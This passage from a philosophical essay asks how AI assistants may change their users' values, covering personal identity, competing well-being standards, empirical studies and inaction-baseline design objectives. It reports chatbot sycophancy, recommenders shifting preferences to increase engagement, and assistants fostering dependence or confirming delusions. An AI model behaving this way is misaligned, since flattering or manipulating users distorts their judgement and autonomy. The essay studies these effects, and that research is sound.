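Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, argues that talk of becoming a new person blurs the distinction between numerical identity and core personality. If "transformative" already means that an experience produces a new person, it is circular to say that someone is numerically new *because* she had a transformative experience. We would first need a separate theory of what keeps a person in existence, and Paul doesn't offer one. Crone also points to how people talk. A new mother who says, "Before I gave birth I didn't know how this experience would change" things, uses "I" for herself both before and after the birth. The experience has changed her understanding of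 the kind of person she is. Crone suspects that even this change often falls short of a transformation, because a new parent may keep the same moral and political beliefs.

How people talk is weak evidence about metaphysics. Chan could also accept most of Crone's argument, since Chan never said that Mara becomes a numerically different person. But the parallel with Depletion holds only if the change creates a person who would not otherwise have existed, and Crone's distinction shows that losing a personality isn't enough to do that.

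### What people count as losing the self

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) used five online studies with American participants to test which changes make someone seem like a different person. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident, and rated the statement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when his mind was unaffected, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

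Four more studies found that people treated moral traits as the most essential. In one, 209 people judged how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In another, 79 people imagined meeting a friend again after forty years. The other two asked about souls that switch bodies (318 people) and about reincarnation (118).

These studies concerned changes in other people. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 people about changes in themselves. The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 (still the same, or still myself) to 100 (completely different, or not myself at all). The last column covers participants who imagined a change without being told whether it was for better or worse.

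| Kind of trait | Pill removes it | Friend changes over forty years | One's own trait changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |

By these judgements, an assistant that changes only its user's tastes leaves most of her self intact. When people rated how much a change altered who an old friend was, a new liking for classical music scored 36 and new cruelty scored 71.

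The direction of a change also mattered. Molouki and Bartels found that people rated improvements in themselves as less disruptive than deteriorations, with averages of 27 and 50. In a further study of 299 people, getting worse in some respect was rated 72 if they had expected to stay the same, but only about 40 if they had expected to get worse. Another 310 people considered a trait they wanted to improve. They rated the disruption at 33 if the trait stayed the same and 15 if it improved. So if Mara hopes to become bolder and the assistant leaves her as she is, she may feel less like herself.

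Molouki, Chen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity* that people's idea of who they are includes a theory of how they will develop, and that changes feel disruptive when they conflict with it. In experiments reported in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) found that changing a feature disrupted identity more when people thought it was causally linked to many of their other features. Urminsky and Bartels note that no single kind of trait consistently mattered most in those experiments, so it is less certain that morality has a special place when people judge changes in themselves.

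None of this shows that a changed person is a numerically different person. In *Nothing Personal*, Starmans and Bloom (2018) object that many such experiments confuse identity with similarity. De Freitas (2018) replies that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people take moral goodness to define a person, so that someone who loses it is gone. Yet the average rating for Jim without a conscience was only slightly past neutral. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2021) also question whether participants were thinking about numerical identity. Urminsky and Bartels observe that someone may say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any contradiction. They think people who say "I wouldn't be me anymore" usually mean they would have changed a lot in a way they don't expect.

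The judgements also lack the symmetry of numerical identity. If the woman who relies on the assistant is Mara, then Mara is that woman. But the present Mara sees that life as a decline and would probably say that she had lost herself, while the later Mara may see the same change as growth and feel that she has become more herself. An assistant could reduce the sense of loss before the change, just as it could change the weights she gives her selves. A designer therefore can't treat her feeling of still being herself as evidence that the assistant hasn't changed her.

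### A missing victim and a shifting standard

Suppose Mara is the same person on every course, in whatever sense matters. That resolves the *missing victim* problem, where a choice seems to be worse for nobody because it determines who exists, since this problem requires different people. It doesn't resolve the *shifting standard* problem, where the answer to which life is better for someone depends on which life she leads, because this requires only that one person's values change.

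Either difficulty can occur without the other. Everyone in Depletion could agree about what makes a life good, and that people would have lived better under Conservation. There would then be a fixed standard for judging lives, but there would still be no victim.

In ordinary life, someone may have a complaint whatever happens, whereas the puzzle in Depletion is that nobody has one. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) notes that a person's idea of the good at one time may radically conflict with her idea of it at another. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) considers conflicts between the different lives that someone could lead. In one case, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. In another, a woman is thinking of getting married. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish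 she were single, but if she stays single, she will wish she were married. Anyone who advises her will face a complaint either way, and her case raises the same question as Mara's about which preferences to use.

Better information about how people will change may not help. Some people want to marry only if they would still want to be married afterwards. Others have ideals, such as the belief that marriage is sacred, that don't depend on their continuing to hold them, so learning that they will lose such an ideal does not weaken it.

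Bykvist shows that two natural principles can contradict each other. Suppose a woman could lead life A or life B. If she leads A, she will rate A at 0, meaning she is indifferent to it, and B at −2. If she leads B, she will rate A at 8 and B at 6. She prefers A whichever life she leads, so A seems better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while leading it and glad of B while leading it, so B seems good for her and A does not.

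Bykvist resolves the contradiction by giving up the idea that a preference she would have in both lives is decisive. He instead compares how much she would favour each life while leading it, which gives B a score of 6 and the other life 0. Mara would give staying a 6, moving a 9 and relying on the assistant a 10, each in the life where she does it, so reliance ranks highest, as it did under the final-reward objective.

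Bykvist's rule counts only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and the later Mara's desire to keep relying on the assistant may not qualify. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, which is false if the assistant changes its user. Finally, he sets aside cases of creating new desires in order to satisfy them, which such an assistant may well do.

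### Mara as one person

To test the objection that opened this section, we assume that Mara is numerically the same person whichever course her life takes, and that the assistant harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would have been at home. The table shows each self's rating of each of the other two lives minus its rating of staying at home.

| Whose ratings | Moving instead of staying | Relying instead of staying |
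|---|---|---|
| Present self | −1 | −4 |
| Self after staying | −3 | −4 |
| Self after moving | +7 | −1 |
| Self after relying | −1 | +6 |

Each change harms her by three of the four sets of values and benefits her only by the set it produces. All the numbers concern the same human being, so we can't choose a row on the grounds that she exists on every course. Under Bykvist's rule, which uses none of the rows, moving is a benefit of 3 and relying is a benefit of 4.

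The objection does succeed when all of a user's possible selves would agree that an outcome is bad. If the assistant's bad advice costs Mara her savings, and she would mind the loss whatever she came to value, then the assistant has harmed her and the non-identity problem does not arise.

### What each view needs

Only a few parts of the six views depend on there being no victim. Parfit's Claim Q and Hare's duty to whoever fills a role both do, and we need neither if Mara remains one person. The list of goods would still be useful, because it replaces the shifting standard with a fixed one.

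Deference to the present self also addresses the shifting standard, by using the values that the user holds now. One version also assumes that a changed person can be a different self. The young Russian's wife can refuse to release her husband only if he is no longer the man to whom she made the promise. Dworkin's defence of advance directives assumes the opposite, that a directive has authority over a patient's care because the life is still her own. If dementia had produced a different person, the directive would apply to someone else's care.

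The appeal to later approval also requires the user to remain the same person. A friend who says "you'll thank me later" expects thanks from the person she is pushing, and thanks from a replacement would not answer that person's objections. If we grant that Mara is the same person, the only remaining problem for this view is that her standard changes, and on this view the resulting self's standard takes priority. Pettigrew's weighted average likewise requires only that a person's ratings change. It would be harder to defend if the selves were different people, because a gain to one person doesn't usually make up for a loss to another.

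The view that judges a change by how it came about borrows from work on missing victims the idea that an act can wrong someone without harming them. Here the victim isn't missing, because an assistant that tricks Mara wrongs a self who already exists. The view therefore needs no theory of identity, and neither does empowerment, which measures what Mara can do. Both views try to avoid ranking the lives she might lead, but the assistant can still shift the standards they use. It can change what she regards as acceptable influence, which the first view relies on. It can also change her goals, which affects empowerment if a designer uses those goals to weight her options.

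## How far do assistants change their users?

How much these problems matter in practice depends on how much assistants change people. Researchers have recently run several large trials, lasting from a single conversation to a few weeks, on how assistants affect users' opinions, decisions and relationships. Mara's values change over years, and such changes are harder to measure.

### Opinions

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how this affects people's views of their own quarrels. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that each writer was in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

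In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers' verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, flattery made people rate themselves about 2 points more in the right in the imagined dispute and 1 point more in the real one. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. They still rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

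Both groups in these experiments heard from an AI, so some of the gap may come from the non-flattering replies persuading people that they were wrong. The participants also answered immediately afterwards, so the experiments measured a belief about one quarrel and an intention rather than a lasting change in values. Someone who decides that she was right to shout at her sister may love her sister as much as before.

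*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments to a person's background or existing opinion made little difference compared with using a larger model, training it differently or telling it which rhetorical strategy to use. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. But people can change their minds about a policy or product because they learned a fact about it, so this kind of persuasion need not change their preferences.

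### Decisions

Many people act on what a chatbot tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,302 British people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

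The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got noticeably worse for about 6–8% of people in every group. The researchers blocked the few replies that a filter flagged as harmful, so ordinary users have less protection. The researchers measured mood and what people said they had done. If someone changes career on a chatbot's advice, the new career may eventually change her values, but three weeks is too soon to tell.

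People may also get into the habit of asking assistants for decisions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how users ask language models personal questions. They call a request oracular if the user wants the model to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or personal message itself. Asking whether to leave a job is oracular, unlike asking what to consider before leaving.

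One study used a language model to sort 68,000 prompts from two public collections. More than 90% of requests were oracular when users wanted to understand someone or to know whether something was right, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do. In the larger collection, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, the oracular share of personal questions did not change significantly.

A second dataset covers a longer period. 52 people donated an analysis of 140,834 prompts they had sent between December 2022 and August 2026, using a tool that kept their conversations private from the researchers. Comparing each person with their own past, Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that the odds of a personal question being oracular rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who began with half of their personal questions in this form would reach 58% after one year and 66% after two. Oracular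 requests stayed about level as a share of all prompts, partly because participants asked for fewer ready-written personal messages. The participants were heavier users than most, since the researchers accepted only people who regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot and had had more than 50 conversations.

When participants ranked their uses of AI before seeing the analysis, only 12 of the 52 put their most frequent use first. They then saw charts of their record with examples from their own conversations. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Overall, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less than they would like. Nineteen intended to make fewer oracular requests, and 7 wanted to use AI more. The researchers did not check whether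 anyone followed through.

The 23 people who wanted to use AI less had acquired a habit without coming to approve of it. If Mara were one of them, she would rely on her assistant but still judge that reliance by something like her old values. The 25 who were content are harder to interpret, because nobody had asked for their views before they started using AI. They may have been judging by values they had always held, or years of use may have changed how much use they considered reasonable.

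An assistant's behaviour can encourage oracular requests. Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. The share of oracular requests was about the same with the flattering chatbot (5.4%) and the challenging one (5.5%), but lower with the one that did neither (4.4%). The gap was small and did not widen over the three weeks.

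In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with a language model that the researchers described as either an AI or another participant. People made oracular requests in 20.0% of their messages when told their partner was an AI and 11.1% when told it was another participant. The model behaved differently in the two roles, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

### Relationships

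In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the main services. About 84% of the participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and few of their conversations were about relationships.

Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

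Two weeks after the trial, with everyone free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had stopped for longer now also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. The autonomy result only just met the usual statistical threshold after correction for multiple tests. Attrition is another reason for caution, because 76% of the two-week group answered this survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but adjustment can't fully make up for missing answers.

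Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. We would expect this if an assistant gradually replaces occasions for talking to other people, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The trial measured feelings and social behaviour, but not whether participants had come to care more or less about having other people in their lives.

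Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version drew on earlier conversations, another drew on a survey the person had filled in, and a third was not personalised. People felt closer to the chatbot and readier to take its advice over time, whichever version they used. Personalisation made no significant difference to closeness, or to how often people accepted impossible suggestions in a later test. After the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions.

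By the end of the trial, people who had used the version with memory or the version with no personal information had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot drew on the survey showed no such drop for friends and experts. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so we can't tell how much of the change over the week came from the chatbot and how much came from thinking about relationships for five days in a row.

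Flattery may have stronger effects on relationships. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with a total of 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a flattering chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on quarrels, worries that people will lose social skills because "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people" (Stanford University, 2026). No trial described here followed people long enough to test that.

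Other results are neutral or positive. Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, which had some effects on attachment, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but did not change how appealing they found it or their social and emotional health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial at several institutions in which students used the well-being app Flourish. The app improved some positive feelings and kept others from declining over the term.

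Cheng, Lam and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions improved people's mood and made them less lonely. This can be true even though giving up assistants reduces loneliness. If Mara feels lonely one evening, talking to her assistant may cheer her up but also replace a call to a friend.

### Values

One result from the five-day trial comes closer to a change in values. By the end, participants rated it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot, by 0.47 points on the rating scale, and to share intimate information with one, by 0.74 points. An assistant could later rely on these changed attitudes when it asks for approval, but Akbulut and colleagues did not check whether the changes lasted.

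The largest study to look at values directly is *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis that Anthropic researchers and colleagues published in January 2026. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers counted a user as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs were false, her value judgements did not reflect her own values, or her actions went against those values. (This is unrelated to the formal measure of empowerment.) A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower its user. After a first screening, Claude Opus 4.5 rated that potential from none to severe in three categories:

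- *Reality distortion*: Claude confirms a doubtful or delusional belief, for example that government agents are following the user.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user leaves personal decisions to Claude, or sends messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted what she had done.

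| Category | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software. The potential was also greater when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. Severe distress was the most common of these, at about 1 conversation in 300. Users usually asked for the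 judgement or script themselves and seldom objected to what they got.

The absence of confirmed value judgement distortion is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the researchers could usually detect it only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Their definition also compares a user's judgements with the values she actually holds, so it doesn't cover changes in the values themselves. If Mara has wholeheartedly come to value relying on her assistant, her judgements would reflect her new values and wouldn't count as distorted.

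The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but remained below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, or its users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating. Signs of actual distortion increased in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

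### How users rated these conversations

The thumbs-up data also bear on whose judgement to trust. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated above average in all three categories. But ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives wrote afterwards, "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, though some had ended relationships or confronted people because of the belief.

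Users approved at the time and disapproved once they had acted, which seems to support letting the later self judge. However, the researchers compared different conversations and did not ask the same people twice. They also identified distorted actions and value judgements partly by looking for regret, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. A user who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result might not have been counted.

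Regret after a conversation is stronger evidence than satisfaction. The exception for false beliefs shows that later approval can be unreliable, because someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory judges the conversation using the belief it encouraged. A user who regrets a message probably has the same values as before and has now seen how it turned out, like the shoppers who learned whether their purchase met their needs.

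The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. Users had appeared to like disempowering replies, but choosing the answers that the model scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common.

### How to detect a changed self

These studies establish that chatbots can influence what people think of a quarrel and what they do in the following weeks, and that giving up assistants makes people slightly less lonely. Whether assistants change what people value over the years is still unknown from this work, because none of the trials measured how people rated different lives they might lead, both before and after using an assistant.

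Questions about well-being are not enough, because people answer them only about the life they are living. Mara would rate her life at 6 if she stayed at home and at 10 if she relied on the assistant. A trial that compared these ratings would show a gain of 4 points, but not that she had rated the life of relying on the assistant at 2 before she began.

To detect the change, researchers would have to ask each participant to rate descriptions of several lives, randomly assign participants to different assistants or to none, and ask for the same ratings a few years later. Suppose Mara rates that life 4 points below staying at home before she relies on the assistant, and 6 points above afterwards. If people like her in the control group still rate it 4 points below, the assistant has shifted her preference between the two lives by 10 points.

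The control group matters because people also change without an assistant. Mara at first rates moving abroad 1 point below staying, and after moving she rates it 7 points above. If she had stayed, she would have come to rate moving 3 points below staying. The assistant's influence is the difference between those two later ratings, which is 10 points. A study that only questioned her before and after the move would measure 8.

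Some of the shift could come from learning what a life is like. Researchers could reduce this effect by giving both groups the same detailed accounts from people who lead each life, and by asking participants to explain any change in their ratings. They could also have participants stop using the assistant for a few months and then ask again, to see whether the new preference outlasts the habit. People may use a rating scale differently after several years, so it would help to ask which life they would choose and what they would give up for it.

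Such a study would be slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues lost a fifth of their participants within weeks, and over several years the people who drop out might be those who changed most. It would also be wrong to assign anyone to years of dependence. Researchers could instead vary something milder, such as whether an assistant gives its own verdict on personal questions or helps users work out theirs, but the differences would be smaller, so the study would need more people. The first ratings should come from people who have hardly used an assistant, and Zhao and colleagues point out that there are fewer such people every year.

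## Can an assistant avoid taking sides?

Nobody can yet measure how much an assistant has changed a given user, so a cautious designer might try to build one that changes its users as little as possible. It would run errands and answer questions, and users' values would develop as they would have without it. The assistant would then never have to choose between the Mara who stays at home and the Mara who loves living abroad.

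This plan uses the inaction baseline as its standard. Carroll and colleagues add it to their dynamic-reward model by giving the assistant an action that does nothing and a policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, that always takes it. Chance affects how people develop even without AI, so this policy leads to many possible histories of the user's values, each with its own probability. They say an assistant influences its user if it changes those probabilities at all.

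### Three objectives built on the baseline

The *natural-shifts* objective judges the user's life by the values she would have had anyway. The assistant chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

At each step, the calculation scores what is actually happening by every set of values the user might have held by then without the assistant, and averages the scores by how likely each set was. For Mara, this means using her present values for the first period and the values she would have after staying for the rest. Over five periods, staying scores 30, moving 17 and relying on the assistant 10.

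Judging by the values a user would have had without the assistant improves on judging everything by her initial values. Charlie's therapy chatbot encouraged his unhealthy patterns of thought. He would have come to question them without it, and under this objective the chatbot would have to respect those doubts. But the values people would have had anyway are not always good. If Bob's brother would have converted him to conspiracy theories within a year, this objective implies that the recommender should start showing them to him a year from now. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant would still make him one, and he would still hate it.

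The *constrained real-time reward* objective forbids any departure from the baseline values. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The assistant first discards every policy that would make any history of Mara's values more or less likely. From the rest, it picks the one that she would rate most highly as she lives through it. It would not make Derek a poet, because that would change him. Moving and relying on the assistant would each change Mara, so she stays at home. The assistant could still find her a cheaper flat, as long as the flat did not alter what she cares about. This condition is strict because $\theta$ covers moods and beliefs as well as values, so cheering her up would break it. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under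 this objective.

They designed their last objective, *ParetoUD*, to allow some influence. Here UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy has this property if every self the user could become rates its results at least as highly as the results of inaction. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that the self with values $\theta$ would give, on average, to the results of policy $\pi$, the condition is

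$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The assistant picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. A tutor or a therapy chatbot may therefore change its user if all her selves would accept the change. Each self compares two lives by its own ratings, so the ratings of different selves don't need the common scale that Pettigrew's averages require.

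Three of Mara's four selves rate moving below staying, and three rate relying below staying. A single objection would have been enough to rule out either option, so she stays at home under this objective too.

### Why unanimity permits so little

Every self has a veto, so each additional self makes agreement less likely. If each had a 90% chance of accepting a course of action, and their verdicts were independent, four selves would all accept it 66% of the time and twenty selves 12% of the time. Real selves agree more often than that because they share a past, but they disagree most about the large changes someone might want advice on.

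The veto also extends to selves that will never exist, because Carroll and colleagues count every set of values that the user could reach under some policy, including policies the assistant would never follow. Suppose that Mara's assistant could make her dread doctors through months of scaremongering. The Mara who dreads doctors would object to a routine check-up, so the assistant could not book one, even though it has no intention of scaring her. A more persuasive assistant could produce more selves who might object, so it would be allowed to do less.

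The rule permits only inaction in Diana's case, as in Bob's. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also prevents Diana's AI trainer from nudging her to exercise when she is tired, so she loses out.

The assistant should help Mara make up a quarrel with her sister if every self it could bring about would rate that life a point above simply staying. But if one way of ending the quarrel is better for her present self and another is better for her later self, both may be Pareto efficient, in which case the objective doesn't choose between them.

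A larger difficulty is that no self can veto inaction. The Mara who moved abroad rates staying at 2 and her own life at 9, so inaction is 7 points worse by her own standards, but the rule gives that difference no weight. The rule is neutral between departures from the baseline, but it favors the baseline over all of them. The table shows what happens if we keep all of Mara's ratings and change only what she would have done without the assistant.

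| Life without the assistant | Self that vetoes any change | Its rating of that life | Its ratings of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Self after staying | 6 | 3 and 2 |
| Move | Self after moving | 9 | 2 and 1 |
| Rely | Self after relying | 10 | 4 and 3 |

ParetoUD keeps Mara in whichever life is the baseline, because the self she would have in that life ranks it first. The other two objectives do the same over five periods. They chose staying because we stipulated that Mara would otherwise have stayed, so the choice depends on how a designer works out what would otherwise have happened.

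### Estimating the baseline

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell tried to do this for recommender systems. A recommender trained for long-run engagement can gain by making its users easier to please, and they wanted designers to be able to detect this before deployment. They trained a model on records of how users had behaved with earlier recommenders, so that it could learn how preferences shift in response to what people see and predict how a new recommender would change the same users. They also defined a range of "safe" shifts, such as those users would have undergone without the system's interference, and penalised recommenders for pushing people outside it.

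In their simulations, the model estimated users' preferences well, and the penalised recommenders avoided manipulation while still generating engagement. Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew their true preferences and could check the estimates. Nobody can do the same for an estimate of who a real person would have become.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues turned the natural shifts into an objective and used the example of Derek to show that this objective can still do harm. Kanwal and Tran's 2026 limit on influence relaxes the constraint by allowing a fixed amount of departure from a comparison policy instead of none.

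Large platforms can also measure a baseline directly. Twitter kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on a reverse-chronological feed, and Huszár and colleagues used this group in 2021 to study which politicians the ranking algorithm amplified. Those users were still on Twitter, so the comparison isolates the effect of personalised ranking but gives no baseline for life without the platform.

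### Without what, exactly?

"Without the assistant" is just as ambiguous for Mara. It might mean that she uses no AI, uses a rival company's assistant, or uses this one but gets only bare facts from it. If the rival's product would have made her dependent, dependence is the baseline, and all three objectives would protect it. A company could excuse almost anything by pointing out that a competitor would have done the same.

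A designer could stipulate that no AI speaks to Mara in the baseline. She would still have her parents, her employer and the advertisements on her phone, and none of these is meant to leave her values unchanged. Her friends would also still have assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates a society in which assistants shift their users' values and people also drift towards the average values of those closest to them. A person who gave up her assistant in that society would still be indirectly influenced by other people's assistants.

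The baseline is even less clear for someone who has used an assistant for ten years. The assistant could switch itself off, but that would be a drastic intervention in the life of a woman who has forgotten how to make decisions alone. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, even two weeks without AI assistants made a small difference to how lonely people felt. The baseline could instead be the life she would have led without the assistant, but then the assistant must guess what values she would have had. Doing nothing could also mean carrying on as usual, which preserves her reliance on it.

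Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define. This advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to build something, but less helpful for an assistant that already has a user, since each option that could count as inaction favours a different future Mara.

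### Refusing and mirroring

Suppose Mara asks whether she should take a job abroad and the assistant declines to advise her. She takes this as a sign that the idea is risky, and stays. The refusal has helped determine which future self she becomes, just as encouraging her to move would have.

A defender of the baseline can reply that causing a change is different from allowing one. We don't usually blame a stranger on a train for failing to talk someone into emigrating. But Mara's assistant advises her and knows her circumstances, so it is closer to a doctor than to a stranger, and a doctor who notices a suspicious mole and says nothing is still involved in what happens to the patient. Silence can also leave a false belief uncorrected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's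 belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, an assistant that avoids the subject misses a fair chance to help him.

The assistant might instead try to mirror its user, adding nothing of its own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains a model of how this could go wrong. The assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it as she changes, but the picture is always somewhat out of date. Because she relies on the assistant, the picture pulls her back towards who she was. Meanwhile her circumstances change, and she learns from experience which values suit them. If we leave out her friends and random variation, and let her circumstances change at a steady speed, the model's equations imply that her values settle at a distance behind them of

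$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which her circumstances change, $w$ is how quickly she learns from them, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant's picture of her influences her, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates that picture. With no assistant, $\alpha$ is 0 and the lag is $v/w$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the lag is three times as long, although the assistant has only reflected her own values to her.

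In the model, people also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so she may not notice. Its creators call the result a trust trap, in which user and assistant keep agreeing while both fall out of step with the world. How much agreement increases use is assumed, not measured. Updating faster shortens the lag, but an assistant that quickly adopts new values will also adopt those it helped create.

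### The rules developers give their assistants

Developers have had to write rules for their models without settled answers to these questions. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that contains its rules for the model. OpenAI published a new version of its rules on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

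The table lists the clauses that bear most directly on Mara and the self that each would favour.

| Developer | What the assistant should do | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives | Present self |
| Anthropic | Give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests | Later selves, or a standard that doesn't depend on preferences |
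| Anthropic | Accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection | Whichever self does the reflecting |
| Anthropic | Avoid influencing people in ways it would be uncomfortable disclosing | No self; the clause concerns how a change comes about |
| OpenAI | Be faithful to human intent | Present self |
| OpenAI | Not treat a decision it predicts as one the user has already made | Present self over later ones |
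| OpenAI | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | No self; the clause concerns what she is able to do |
| Microsoft | Remain under human control | Whoever is in charge at the time |

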